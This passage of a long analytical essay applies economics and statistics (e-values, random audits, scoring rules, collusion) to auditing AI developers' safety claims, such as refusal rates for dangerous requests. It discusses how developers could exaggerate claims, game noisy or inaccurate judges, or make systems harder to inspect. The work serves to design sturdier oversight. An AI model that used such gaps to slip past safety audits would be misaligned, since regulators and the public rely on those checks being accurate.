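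These calculations probably overstate the temptation, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge. They leave out lawsuits, damage to reputation, further checks by the FDA and insurers' reluctance to pay for a drug with weak evidence. A company that knowingly sold a placebo would be unlikely to earn $10 billion from it.

### Rewards that grow with the evidence

A regulator has options between full approval and rejection. It could let a developer earn more when the evidence is stronger, for example by capping the profit from an approved product. Bates and colleagues call this a statistical contract. The applicant pays C for a test with result Z and receives a licence to earn at most f(Z). A bad applicant has no reason to apply if the expected value of its licence is no more than C.

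Statisticians have a name for a measure of evidence with this property. An e-value is a number, never negative, that is calculated from the data and averages at most 1 whenever the claim under test is false. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet that the product is good. If the product is actually bad, the bet does not make money on average, so a large payout is evidence that it is good. Dividing the condition on the licence by C gives

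average of f(Z)/C ≤ 1, for every bad product.

This is the definition of an e-value, so the contracts that deter applicants who know their product is bad are exactly the e-values multiplied by the cost of the test.

In the running case, one possible e-value is the probability of the result if the refusal rate is 97%, divided by its probability if the rate is 95%. Each refusal multiplies the e-value by 0.97/0.95, and each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.05. If the test costs the developer $100,000, the licences are as follows.

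| Failures out of 400 | e-value | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | $10,000 |
| 15 | 1.4 | $143,000 |
| 12 | 7.1 | $706,000 |
| 10 | 20 | $2.0 million |
| 8 | 59 | $5.9 million |

A developer exactly at 95% receives a licence worth $100,000 on average, which only covers the test. One below 95% loses money on average.

An ordinary pass mark is also a contract of this kind. A borderline product passes with probability α and then earns the full profit R, so f(Z)/C averages αR/C. This average is at most 1 when α is at most C/R, which is the earlier rule with the borderline case included.

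Bates and colleagues suggest that the regulator should let each applicant propose any contract and accept it if it passes this check. They show that an applicant who knows its product is good and wants the highest expected profit will choose an all-or-nothing test at the level C/R. Suppose the market is worth $10 million, so the level is 1%. A developer at 97% would expect about $2.1 million from the graded licences in the table, with each capped at $10 million, and $3.4 million from a contract that pays $10 million for ten failures or fewer. The developer chooses using its own knowledge of the market, so the regulator does not need to know R. But the regulator must be able to enforce the cap. Otherwise a developer with a $1 billion market could choose the contract for a $10 million market and ignore the cap.

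E-values also allow testing in stages. A developer with 12 failures in the first batch can stake its $706,000 licence, plus the $100,000 cost of a second batch, on a new test. Another 12 failures would raise the licence to $5.7 million. Each stage is at best a fair bet for a bad product, so a developer with one cannot expect to gain by choosing when to stop. With an ordinary test, a developer that kept adding requests until its score looked good would pass too often.

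Bates and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that a set of contracts gives the regulator the best worst-case result if and only if no bad applicant can profit from it. If some bad applicants can profit by entering, then in a population made up almost entirely of them, the harm from lucky passes outweighs the bounded benefit from the few good products. If none can, the worst result is that nobody enters and the regulator gets zero, which is the most any scheme can guarantee because the whole population might be bad.

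That guarantee is weak, since a regulator that rejects everyone also gets zero. A further theorem shows that if the public benefit from a good product rises linearly with its licence, offering every contract that deters bad applicants is at least as good as offering only some of them, whatever the population of applicants.

Both theorems assume that applicants know their own quality and that the regulator knows the cost of the test and what scores bad products get on it. They also assume that a developer who doesn't apply does no harm. That last assumption is reasonable when nobody may sell without approval, but not when the reward is a subsidy and a developer can sell an unsafe system without it.

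### When applicants choose the size of the test

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), companies decide how many patients to enrol. The regulator sets a threshold for the p-value, which is the probability that a product no better than the existing treatment would do at least as well as the tested product did. For a product exactly as good as the existing treatment, this threshold is the false-pass rate.

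A company whose drug is worse than the existing treatment will choose the smallest trial allowed, because it costs the least and gives the drug the best chance of passing by luck. The break-even rule therefore uses the cost of the smallest permitted trial, even if honest companies run much larger ones. A regulator can deter companies with worse drugs from applying by raising the minimum trial size.

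Hossain and colleagues define a critical threshold at which a company with a borderline product is just willing to enter. A lower threshold is stricter, and below the critical one no bad products enter, so lowering it further only loses good ones. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, but it may be above it if the regulator will accept some bad products in return for more good ones.

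They also find that the regulator can misread its own records. When it loosens the threshold, applicants begin to submit products that are only slightly better than the existing treatment, and many of these fail. The failure rate among the good products submitted can then rise even though fewer good products are lost overall. The regulator sees the additional failures but not the good products that went unsubmitted under the stricter threshold.

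Hossain and colleagues use public data on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, and conclude that the common threshold of 0.05 is about right for drugs with typical revenue. For a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue, the critical threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2, which suggests that the usual level may keep out effective drugs with small markets. These figures depend on treating research and development as part of the cost of applying. The median fixed cost for a cancer drug is about $650 million, 13 times the trial cost that Bates and colleagues use. A company that has already spent most of this money cannot recover it by not applying, so only the remaining cost deters it. The analysis also uses a single threshold of 0.05, although the FDA usually expects two trials at that level.

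A single test may also support several claims. If a $10 million trial gives an ineffective drug three separate 5% chances of a $100 million approval, the company expects $15 million in revenue and will apply. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus show in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the right correction for multiple claims depends on how the cost of testing rises with their number. The regulator should divide the permitted error among the claims if the cost is the same for any number of them, but needs no correction if each additional claim adds its own full cost.

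### Applicants who doubt their own product

The break-even rule deters a company that knows its drug is ineffective, but most companies are unsure. Take the case in which approval is worth $100 million and the 5% test seemed to keep all ineffective drugs away. A company that believes its drug is ineffective with probability q expects to pass with probability 0.05q + 0.80(1 − q). It will pay $10 million for the trial as long as its chance of passing is at least 10%, which holds for any q up to 93%. If every applicant correctly put q at 93%, 47% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

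Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, prove a general limit of this kind. For companies that care only about expected profit, and a fixed reward, a simple version is

share of approvals that are bad ≤ α × profit / cost.

A regulator that will tolerate a bad share of 10% should therefore set α at about a tenth of the break-even level. In the example, this means 1% instead of 10%. The limit holds because a company applies only if it is at least somewhat confident. Shi and colleagues also derive a tighter limit that uses the chance that good products pass, and prove that nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the applicants.

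Companies that dislike risk need more confidence before they will pay for a trial, so the regulator can use a looser test. In one FDA example, a single trial costs $200 million, an ineffective drug passes 0.5% of the time, an effective drug earns $25 billion, and an ineffective one earns only $800 million. Under these assumptions, at most 39% of approved drugs are ineffective if companies are indifferent to risk, and at most 23% if they are strongly averse to it. A regulator that ignores risk aversion may make the test so strict that nobody applies.

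### Offering a choice of pass marks

A single threshold will not perfectly suit either confident or doubtful applicants. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) proposes a menu of options, each with a threshold, a reward and a cost. If the regulator designs the menu well, applicants' choices reveal how confident they are.

Suppose the reward is $100 million and the trial has the same accuracy as before. The basic option costs $10 million and uses a strict test that passes 1% of bad products and 56% of good ones. For another $15 million, an applicant can take a looser test that passes 5% of bad products and 80% of good ones. If an applicant thinks its product has a 20% chance of being bad, the looser test raises its chance of passing by about 20 percentage points. The increase is worth $20 million, so the applicant pays for it. If an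 applicant thinks the chance is 70%, the increase is only about 10 points, worth $10 million, so it keeps the strict test. If these beliefs are accurate, about 1.5% of the confident group's approvals and 4% of the doubtful group's will be bad. If everyone took the looser test, 13% of the doubtful group's approvals would be bad.

Shi and colleagues prove that a regulator in full control of thresholds, rewards and costs can match the accuracy it would have if it knew every applicant's beliefs, at almost no more cost than a single contract. However, the cheapest menus of contracts leave applicants nearly indifferent between the options, so a small misjudgement could lead one to choose wrongly. The regulator must also know how often good products pass at each threshold. If the market fixes the reward, as it does for drugs, the menu can separate only some applicants, and the additional cost no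 longer falls to almost nothing.

### Applying the rule to AI safety

Clinical trials are expensive, so the break-even rule permits false-pass rates of 1% or even 10%. An AI test can cost very little compared with the value of the right to sell a leading model. If the test costs the developer $100,000 and approval is worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate must be below 1 in 10,000. If the regulator pays for the test and applying is free, no false-pass rate above zero will deter a bad applicant. The regulator would then need a fee, a deposit or a penalty. A later section discusses how to set these without driving away honest developers.

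With 400 requests, a false-pass rate of 1 in 10,000 allows only five failures. A developer at 97%, well above the standard, would pass only 2% of the time. With 4,000 requests, the pass mark is about 96.3%, and the same developer would pass more than 99% of the time. Cheap testing makes bluffing more attractive, but it also makes the longer test affordable. These figures assume that the requests are independent and the judge is accurate. A systematic error of even one percentage point would make the true false-pass rate many times higher than 1 in 10,000. A later section covers how to find such errors.

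Profits are also harder to predict for a general-purpose AI system than for a drug with a known group of patients, but the pass mark is not very sensitive to them. If the regulator assumes a profit ten times larger and cuts the false-pass rate from 1% to 0.1%, the pass mark rises by about 0.8 points on the 400-request test and by less than 0.3 points on the longer one. A regulator with a long test can therefore assume a high profit, but with a short test the same caution could exclude many safe developers. Capping profits, as e-value contracts require, looks much less practical, because it is hard to determine how much of a developer's income comes from one approval.

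How well a developer knows its own quality depends on the claim. It can estimate an ordinary refusal rate to within a fraction of a percentage point by running thousands of its own test requests. For this kind of claim, it probably knows more about its likely score than a drug company does before a trial, so the simple break-even rule fits fairly well.

The rule fits poorly when the claim concerns very rare failures. For the first section's claim about pathogen requests, requiring 30,000 clean trials only lowers the false-pass rate to 5%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 92,000 clean trials, and a system ten times safer than the claim would still fail that test 60% of the time. The developer cannot learn its own failure rate with many fewer trials, so it may apply in good faith without knowing whether its claim is true. In that case, the regulator would need a false-pass rate well below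 the break-even level to limit the share of bad approvals, which would require an even longer test.

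## Deciding which claims to audit

A regulator can afford to run a 400-request test on every developer that applies, but it may not be able to afford a 92,000-request test or a month of attacks by weapons experts for each one. It must then choose which claims to audit, while still giving the developers it doesn't audit a reason to be honest. The problem is easiest when an audit is expensive but always reveals the true level. The solutions for that case are a baseline for noisy audits, which the next section covers.

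Lying does not pay if

audit rate × total loss if caught ≥ gain from lying.

A developer caught lying loses its reward as well as any fine. Suppose an honest claim of 93% earns $2 million and a claim of 95% earns $10 million. A developer at 93% gains $8 million from a successful lie. If the regulator catches the lie and pays nothing, the developer loses the $10 million it would otherwise have received, so the regulator must audit 80% of the claims of 95% to deter lying. A fine of $30 million raises the loss to $40 million and lowers the necessary audit rate to 20%.

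The gain from lying also depends on what the developer would be paid for an honest lower claim. If a developer at 93% were entitled to nothing, it would gain the whole $10 million by claiming 95%. Without a fine, the regulator would then have to audit every claim of 95%, so all-or-nothing rewards are the most expensive kind to police.

In *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe*, Polinsky applies the same reasoning to offenders who hide their wealth to escape a fine. The best penalty for hiding wealth equals the original fine divided by the audit probability. If the fine is $1 million and the authority audits a quarter of offenders, the penalty should be $4 million. Limited liability caps fines, which keeps a regulator from combining an enormous fine with almost no audits, so much of the theory concerns what a regulator can achieve under a cap.

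### Why audits should be random

Economists call this problem costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which began the literature on it, considers an entrepreneur who knows how much a business has earned and an investor who can find out only by paying for an audit. The best contract resembles a loan, because the investor audits only when the entrepreneur reports a low income, which is what a dishonest entrepreneur would want to report. A developer that wants a safety reward would instead be tempted to make high safety claims, so the regulator should audit those.

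Townsend's investor always audits certain reports and never audits the rest. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) describes later work that introduced random audits. Border and Sobel (1987) allowed them while limiting payments, and gave examples in which the best contract combines rare audits with large rewards. Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed that random audits can also be best when the borrower dislikes risk.

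One reason random audits are cheaper is that certain detection often deters lying more than necessary. With the $30 million fine, auditing 20% of the claims of 95% already makes lying unprofitable, and auditing all of them would cost five times as much.

The other reason is that the regulator can pay more to claimants whose honesty it has verified. Without a fine, the earlier case needed an 80% audit rate. Suppose the regulator instead audits only 20% of the claims of 95%, paying $2.5 million for each one it does not audit and $40 million for each one that an audit confirms. An honest developer still receives $10 million on average. A liar has an 80% chance of receiving $2.5 million and otherwise gets nothing, so it averages $2 million, the same as it would have received for telling the truth.

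The regulator could take this further, with a 2% audit rate and a $400 million reward. Ahmadzadeh notes that when rewards are in money, there may be no best scheme, because a larger reward would always save a little more on audits. Real developers would dislike such a lottery, and a regulator would find it hard to justify paying $40 million for a system that deserves $10 million. Similarly, in Ahmadzadeh's own model, where a regulator sets pollution limits, the best scheme gives a firm a laxer limit after an audit has confirmed its claim, even though the regulator then knows that the limit is too lax. Ahmadzadeh considers it unrealistic that a regulator could make such promises.

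### Awarding a single prize

Sometimes the reward cannot be divided. Suppose a government has one contract to award and wants to give it to the AI developer with the safest system, but every developer wants it. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, found the best way to award such a reward when the government can use audits but not payments or fines.

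Suppose each developer's value to the government is between 0 and 1, and an audit costs 0.08. A simple truthful rule is to audit the developer with the highest claim and give it the contract if the claim is true. A liar can never win, and the government pays for only one audit no matter how many developers compete.

The rule wastes money when every claim is below 0.08, because the audit then costs more than the contract is worth. The government does better to give the contract to a developer without an audit. If it always chooses the same developer in such cases, it can save on another audit too. When that developer is the only one to claim more than 0.08, it would have won whatever it claimed, so it had no reason to lie and the government doesn't need to check. Finally, the government can improve the rule by choosing the threshold carefully instead of setting it by the audit cost alone.

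In the resulting favoured-agent mechanism, the government names a favoured developer and a threshold. If every other developer's claimed value, minus the cost of auditing it, is below the threshold, the favoured developer wins the contract without an audit. Otherwise, the government audits the developer with the highest claim net of audit cost, which may be the favoured one, and awards it the contract if the claim is true. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal scheme is essentially a rule of this kind or a random choice among several such rules.

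The threshold is t* − c, where c is the cost of auditing the favoured developer and t* solves

E(t) = E(max(t, t*)) − c.

Here t is the favoured developer's value and E denotes an average over the possible values of t. The left side is what the government expects if it gives the favoured developer the contract without an audit. The right side is what it expects from an audited competition against a rival worth t*, if both developers cost the same to audit. The two sides are equal at the threshold.

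If values are uniformly distributed and c is 0.08, t* is 0.4. With two developers, the favoured one wins automatically when its rival claims less than 0.4. The government then gets an average value of 0.61 after audit costs, compared with 0.59 if it always audits the higher claim and 0.50 if it never audits. With ten developers, the chance that all nine rivals claim less than 0.4 is below 1 in 3,000, so favouring one developer hardly matters and the government almost always audits one claim.

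The developer to favour is the one with the highest t* − c. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a developer is more likely to be the right choice if its expected quality is higher, its quality is less uncertain, or it is more expensive to audit. In one of their examples, the favoured agent is very costly to audit and has an expected value of 1, while its rival is cheap to audit and has a value uniformly distributed between 0.99 and 1.99. The favoured agent still wins only about 1% of the time. But no agent is ever worse off for being favoured, so a real developer might make its system harder to inspect in order to become the favoured one. The model does not cover this because it takes audit costs as given.

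The rule also requires the government to know how each developer's quality is distributed. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a government that knows only the averages. It gets the best guaranteed result by giving the prize to the developer with the highest average and auditing nobody. In the worst case, the developers also know only these averages, so an audit would reveal nothing new.

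If the audit comes after the award and the penalty is capped, a developer caught lying may keep part of its gain. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) find that the best rule in this case depends on the number of competitors. With few competitors, the highest claim wins, but the rule sets a minimum and maximum claim. With many, the rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist. Including some low claims gives weaker developers something to gain from honesty.

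### Rewards that rise with the claim

Most safety rewards can go to more than one developer. A regulator might pay each developer a subsidy that depends on how safe its system is. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study the same problem using a home exam. Students report their own scores and can cheat freely, but the teacher can call some of them in for a retest. The teacher wants each student's grade to match their true level, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the regulator's case, the grade corresponds to the developer's reward as a fraction of the maximum reward.

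Meir and colleagues require honesty to be every claimant's best choice, whatever the others do. An honest claimant must never receive less than its true level, and no fine can exceed a cap, ξ. Within these limits, they want few audits and little overpayment, the amount by which an honest claimant's expected reward exceeds its true level.

Their solution, the monotone-cutoff scheme, has a single number to choose, the cutoff γ. The regulator accepts any claim up to γ without an audit and pays γ for it. It audits a higher claim, r, with probability

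(r − γ)/(r + ξ).

A claimant receives r if the regulator does not audit the claim or if an audit confirms it. A claimant caught lying receives nothing and pays ξ.

The formula restates the deterrence condition. Any claimant can guarantee itself γ by making a low claim, so a successful lie gains it r − γ. If the regulator catches the lie, the claimant loses the reward r and pays the fine ξ, for a total loss of r + ξ. The audit rate is the gain divided by this loss.

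With γ = 0.5 and no fine, a claim of 0.9 has a 44% chance of being audited. A liar then has a 56% chance of receiving 0.9, which is worth 0.5 on average. If the fine is 1, equal to the highest reward, the audit rate falls to 21%. The liar receives 0.9 with probability 0.79 and loses 1 with probability 0.21, which is again worth 0.5 on average. With or without the fine, a liar expects 0.5 from any claim above the cutoff.

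| Claim | Audit rate with no fine | Audit rate with a fine of 1 | Honest claimant receives | Liar expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 6% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 14% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 21% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Only claimants whose true level is below 0.5 receive more than that level. A higher cutoff means fewer audits but more overpayment. If true levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there is no fine, a regulator using a cutoff of 0.5 must audit 15% of claimants and overpays claimants by 0.125 on average. With a cutoff of 0.25, it must audit 40% and overpays by about 0.03. To avoid overpayment entirely, it would have to audit everyone. With a fine of 1, it could avoid overpayment by auditing 31%.

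Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme meeting their requirements can improve on this trade-off. If the most a liar can expect from such a scheme is g, every honest claimant must also expect at least g, because honesty must be at least as good as lying. Claimants with true levels below g are therefore overpaid by at least as much as in a monotone-cutoff scheme with γ = g. An honest claimant at r must receive at least r when the regulator does not audit it, and someone who falsely claims r receives the same when not audited. To keep the liar's expected reward to at most g, the regulator must audit the claim with probability at least (r − g)/(r + ξ), which is the monotone-cutoff rate. Any scheme that meets the requirements therefore needs at least as many audits and at least as much overpayment as the monotone-cutoff scheme with γ = g.

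How well the scheme performs depends on the spread of true levels. Meir and colleagues apply it to the 2013 distribution of American taxpayers across tax brackets. A level of 1 means owing no tax, and the tax office takes the whole income of anyone it catches lying. No taxpayer has a true level near zero, so a cutoff of 0.6 causes no overpayment, and it requires auditing 30% of taxpayers. Raising the cutoff to 0.75, which caps the tax rate at 25%, lowers the share audited to 14.6% and causes an average overpayment of only 0.003. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, the scheme could keep average overpayment below 5% of the grade while checking 20% of students. These results are calculated from published distributions, so they do not show whether real taxpayers or students would respond as the theory predicts.

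How much an AI regulator needs to audit depends on how much rewards vary between developers, not on how much refusal rates vary. Suppose that every system refuses at least 80% of dangerous requests and the subsidy is proportional to the refusal rate. With a cutoff of 0.8 and no fine, the regulator would audit 16% of developers claiming a 95% refusal rate and overpay nobody. If the subsidy instead starts from zero at 80% and reaches its maximum at 100%, some developers may be entitled to nothing, and the regulator can avoid overpayment only by auditing everyone. But this steeper subsidy gives developers five times the incentive to improve. A regulator that wants strong incentives must therefore spend more on audits, impose fines or accept some overpayment.

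To choose the best cutoff, the regulator needs to know how true levels are distributed. If it doesn't, it can estimate the distribution for each claimant from the other claimants' reports, so that no claimant can influence its own cutoff. Meir and colleagues show that this adds at most 1/n to the average overpayment, where n is the number of claimants, and requires no extra audits. The addition is negligible with thousands of taxpayers, but with five leading AI developers it could be as much as 0.2, which is too large for the guarantee to be very useful.

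The scheme fails when the audit is noisy, because it treats any difference between the claim and the result as a lie. A developer whose true refusal rate is 95% gets exactly 380 refusals out of 400 only about 9% of the time, so it would lose its reward for an honest claim in the other 91% of audits. The next section describes different schemes that the same researchers propose for noisy audits.

### When claimants coordinate

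In the monotone-cutoff scheme, a claimant below the cutoff expects the same reward whether it tells the truth or lies. Theorists usually assume that people tell the truth when they are indifferent, but a regulator may not want to depend on this. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume instead that whenever the rules allow more than one equilibrium, the claimants choose the one worst for the regulator.

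In the paper's main example, half the claimants have a low level and half have a high level. The regulator pays 1 for a low claim and 2 for a high claim, and a liar it catches must pay 4. An audit costs 1. Before payment, an honest low claimant is worth 3 to the regulator and an honest high claimant is worth 4, but a low claimant that passes as high is worth nothing. If the regulator audits a share p of high claims, a low claimant expects 2 − 4p from lying and 1 from honesty. These are equal when p is 25%.

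At an audit rate just above 25%, all claimants are honest and the regulator gets almost 1.875 per claimant. At exactly 25%, low claimants are indifferent between lying and honesty, and if they all lie, the regulator gets only 0.25. This example has no best audit rate, because low claimants might lie at 25%, and any higher rate could be lowered slightly and still keep them honest. In practice, the regulator needs only a small margin above the threshold. In the monotone-cutoff example without a fine, raising the audit rate for claims of 0.9 from 44% to 46% would reduce a liar's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.486, so low claimants would strictly prefer to be honest.

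It isn't always worth preventing every false claim. In Das and colleagues' simulations, the regulator sometimes does best by letting low claimants pass as something higher. With the payments in the example above, the regulator would do better to audit nobody and accept the false claims if fewer than about 6% of claimants were low. That threshold would be much lower if a false claim could cause serious harm, as it could with weapons or hacking.

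Coordination is more dangerous when the regulator has a fixed number of audits. Suppose there are 100 claimants in the example. If all are honest, 50 make high claims, and 13 audits cover 26% of them, which is enough to deter lying. But if everyone makes a high claim, the same 13 audits cover only 13%. Lying then brings 1.48 on average, compared with 1 for honesty, so lying is the better choice when everyone else lies. Das and colleagues prove that no audit rule can exclude this outcome if the budget is below a certain level, which is 25 audits here.

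With a budget of 26 audits, the regulator can give low claimants a reason to be honest even if everyone else makes a high claim. It can announce that it will carry out 13 audits if about half of the claims are high, and 26 if more are high than it expects. If everyone made a high claim, the audit rate would still be 26%, and each low claimant would prefer to be honest. The regulator therefore needs the capacity for 26 audits but will normally use only half.

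If the regulator can instead buy any number of audits at a fixed price, it gains nothing by adjusting the rates after seeing the claims, provided that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. A regulator that does not know how many claimants are low can also learn good rates over repeated rounds. However, Das and colleagues assume that audits are always accurate and that there are so many claimants that no single one affects the overall pattern. They leave small groups and noisy audits to future work. Both matter for AI, where a few large developers might coordinate more easily than thousands of benefit applicants would.

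When audits are scarce, the regulator may also have to change the rewards. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal that can audit only a fixed number of claimants. The best scheme randomly audits claims above a cutoff and sets rewards that differ from what the principal would otherwise give.

### Keeping the promise to audit

All these schemes assume that the regulator commits in advance to carrying out its audits. Without that commitment, a regulator that expects every claim to be true is tempted to skip the audits, since they would find nothing.

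Suppose an audit costs $1 million, catching a false claim saves the regulator a $10 million reward, and the regulator cares only about its budget. It will audit only if at least 10% of claims are false. If fewer are false, it stops auditing and lying becomes profitable. If more are false, it audits every claim and lying stops being profitable. The share of false claims therefore settles at about 10%. A regulator that also wants to prevent harm has more reason to audit, so it would face fewer false claims, but some would remain.

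Outsiders may find it hard to hold the regulator to its promise. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that random audits are difficult to monitor and that audit effort may be impossible to observe. If a regulator promises to audit 20% of claims and audits none of the first five, nobody can tell whether this was chance. Ahmadzadeh gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which cannot credibly promise to audit a fixed percentage of firms. Federal law fixes the emission standards it enforces, but Congress decides its enforcement budget each year, and its priorities change between administrations.

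One remedy is to make the reward depend on the audit. In Ahmadzadeh's model, a regulator can commit to pollution standards but not to inspections. It announces that if a firm asks for a laxer standard and no inspection follows, the firm will face a standard so strict that it would rather shut down. The regulator gains nothing if the firm shuts down, so it has a reason to inspect. A safety regulator could similarly withhold the reward for a high claim until it has completed the audit. It would then have to audit every such claim, losing the savings from random audits. Ahmadzadeh finds that this is the best a regulator can do if it can commit only to standards. A regulator that can commit only to inspections does no better and may do worse.

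Another option is to give the decision to someone else. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as it would with full commitment by putting a manager in charge of tax audits and basing the manager's pay only on totals that the public can observe. A later section discusses how to choose and pay auditors.

The regulator can also charge fees that cover the cost of audits. In a preliminary working paper, *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment*, Pollrich (2015) considers a buyer whose supplier may exaggerate its costs. If the buyer can commit to audits, any penalty should be either zero or as large as possible, since larger penalties allow fewer audits. Without commitment, a moderate penalty can be useful. The buyer charges a supplier that reports high costs a fee equal to the cost of the audit,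 even if the audit confirms the report, and raises the price in advance to compensate honest suppliers. Because the fee covers the cost of the audit, the buyer has no reason to break its promise to carry it out.

In the safety case, suppose an audit costs $100,000 and the regulator promises to audit 20% of high claims. It would charge $100,000 to each honest developer it audits and add $20,000 to the reward for every high claim, so an honest developer would break even on average. The regulator would recover the cost of each audit but gain nothing by carrying one out, which makes its promise believable but not guaranteed.

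Pollrich also finds that an inaccurate audit can have the same effect. Suppose the maximum penalty is $10 million and the audit wrongly finds 1% of honest claimants guilty. The regulator then collects an average of $100,000 from each audit of an honest claimant, which again covers the cost. Pollrich proves that, for a range of moderate penalty caps, the buyer gains from audits that make errors of this size, but does best with no audits if they are perfectly accurate and penalties must be zero or maximal. This result holds only if the error rate matches the cost of the audit and the size of the penalty, so it does not justify noisy tests in general. Relying on errors also has a disadvantage compared with a fee, because the regulator comes to depend on income from punishing honest developers. Instead of a predictable $100,000 charge, those developers face a 1% chance of a $10 million penalty,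 which could bankrupt a small company.

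## Setting rewards and penalties when honest claimants can fail

If an audit is perfect, a regulator can fine every developer that scores below its claim, because only liars do. When the audit is noisy, nearly half of honest developers also score below their claims. For example, a developer that truthfully claims its system refuses 93% of dangerous requests will score below 93% in about 45% of 400-request tests. If it claims 95% instead, it will score below its claim 93% of the time. The regulator can still learn something from the audit, but many of the fines would fall on developers that told the truth.

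### What a fine costs an honest claimant

Let q be the audit rate, F the total amount that a claimant loses by failing an audit, and g the gain from a successful lie. A liar fails an audit with probability β, the detection rate, and an honest claimant fails with probability α, the false-alarm rate. The liar expects to lose qβF and the honest claimant expects to lose qαF, so honesty is the better choice if

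q(β − α)F ≥ g.

Only the difference between the two rates deters lying. If honest and dishonest claimants fail equally often, no fine is large enough.

Suppose that the regulator audits a quarter of all claims and that a lie is worth $10 million.

| | β = 0.9, α = 0.1 | β = 0.6, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fine that deters lying | $50 million | $200 million |
| Honest claimant's chance of paying it | 2.5% | 10% |
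| Honest claimant's expected loss | $1.25 million | $20 million |

The worse test needs a fine four times as large, and an honest claimant is four times as likely to pay it, so the claimant's expected loss is 16 times as large. At the smallest fine that deters lying, this loss equals gα/(β − α). It doesn't depend on the audit rate, because more frequent audits allow a smaller fine but make honest claimants pay it more often. To reduce the loss, the regulator needs a better test or a reward that makes lying less valuable.

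Some honest developers will respond by not applying. A developer that values the reward at $5 million after costs can still expect to gain $3.75 million under the better test, but would lose $15 million on average under the worse one. The developers that still apply are those that value the reward most, and they do not necessarily have the safest systems. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, argue that mistaken acquittals and mistaken convictions in court both weaken deterrence, and that mistaken convictions also discourage people from useful activities. Immordino and Polo (2008) similarly conclude that firms innovate less when they fear wrongful punishment.

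The regulator could compensate honest developers by adding $20 million to every claimant's reward. This would cost the regulator nothing on average, since fines on honest claimants bring in the same amount. But one honest developer in ten would still owe $200 million. If a developer would go bankrupt after losing $30 million, a larger fine would not deter it any further, so the worse test would deter only lies worth up to $1.5 million. The law may also cap the fine. Das and colleagues cite China's export-control authority, which fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. If turnover equalled the gain from lying, that range would include the $50 million fine but not the $200 million one.

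The regulator can lower the false-alarm rate by allowing a margin. Suppose each percentage point claimed is worth $1 million and the audit rate is still 25%. Without a margin, it takes a fine of about $17 million to stop the developer at 93% from claiming 95%, and an honest developer expects to lose $1.9 million. If the regulator imposes the fine only when the score is more than two points below the claim, the fine needed rises to about $20 million, but the honest developer's expected loss falls to less than $0.3 million. However, the margin makes small lies harder to deter. A developer at 94.5% that claims 95% would fail about 8% of its audits, compared with 4% if it were honest, and deterring it would take a fine of about $44 million.

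When the error has a known limit, a margin can prevent honest people from ever being punished. Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, use the example of checking people's reported locations with a GPS device. If the device is never wrong by more than a certain distance, the verifier can ignore all smaller discrepancies. They find that even without false alarms, truthfulness requires either very large fines, which they doubt anyone could enforce, or a number of checks that grows with the number of people. A test score has no such limit on its error, so an AI regulator faces the same choice and must also deal with false alarms.

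### Paying by a scoring rule

The regulator can avoid deciding who lied by using a scoring rule, a method from weather forecasting that rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

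*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Brier's rule is a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of rain and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A forecast of 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.25. Without the square, the penalty would be the absolute difference between p and y, and the forecaster would exaggerate, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest forecast and only 0.30 for a forecast of certain rain.

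In a safety audit, the claim takes the place of the forecast and the score takes the place of the weather. One proper rule that Meir and colleagues use pays 2rs − r² for a claim r and a score s, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a developer whose true level is t, the average payment is

2rt − r² = t² − (r − t)².

The developer does best by claiming t, and a lie costs it the square of the exaggeration. The payment changes gradually with the score, so an honest developer that is slightly unlucky receives slightly less. Under a fine, whether it loses millions can depend on a single request. The regulator does not need to know the size or shape of the noise, because only the average score enters the formula.

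The average score must equal the true level, however. With the automated judge that misses half of the harmful answers, a developer whose true level is 90% will claim 95%, because the rule rewards it for reporting its expected score, even when that differs from the true level.

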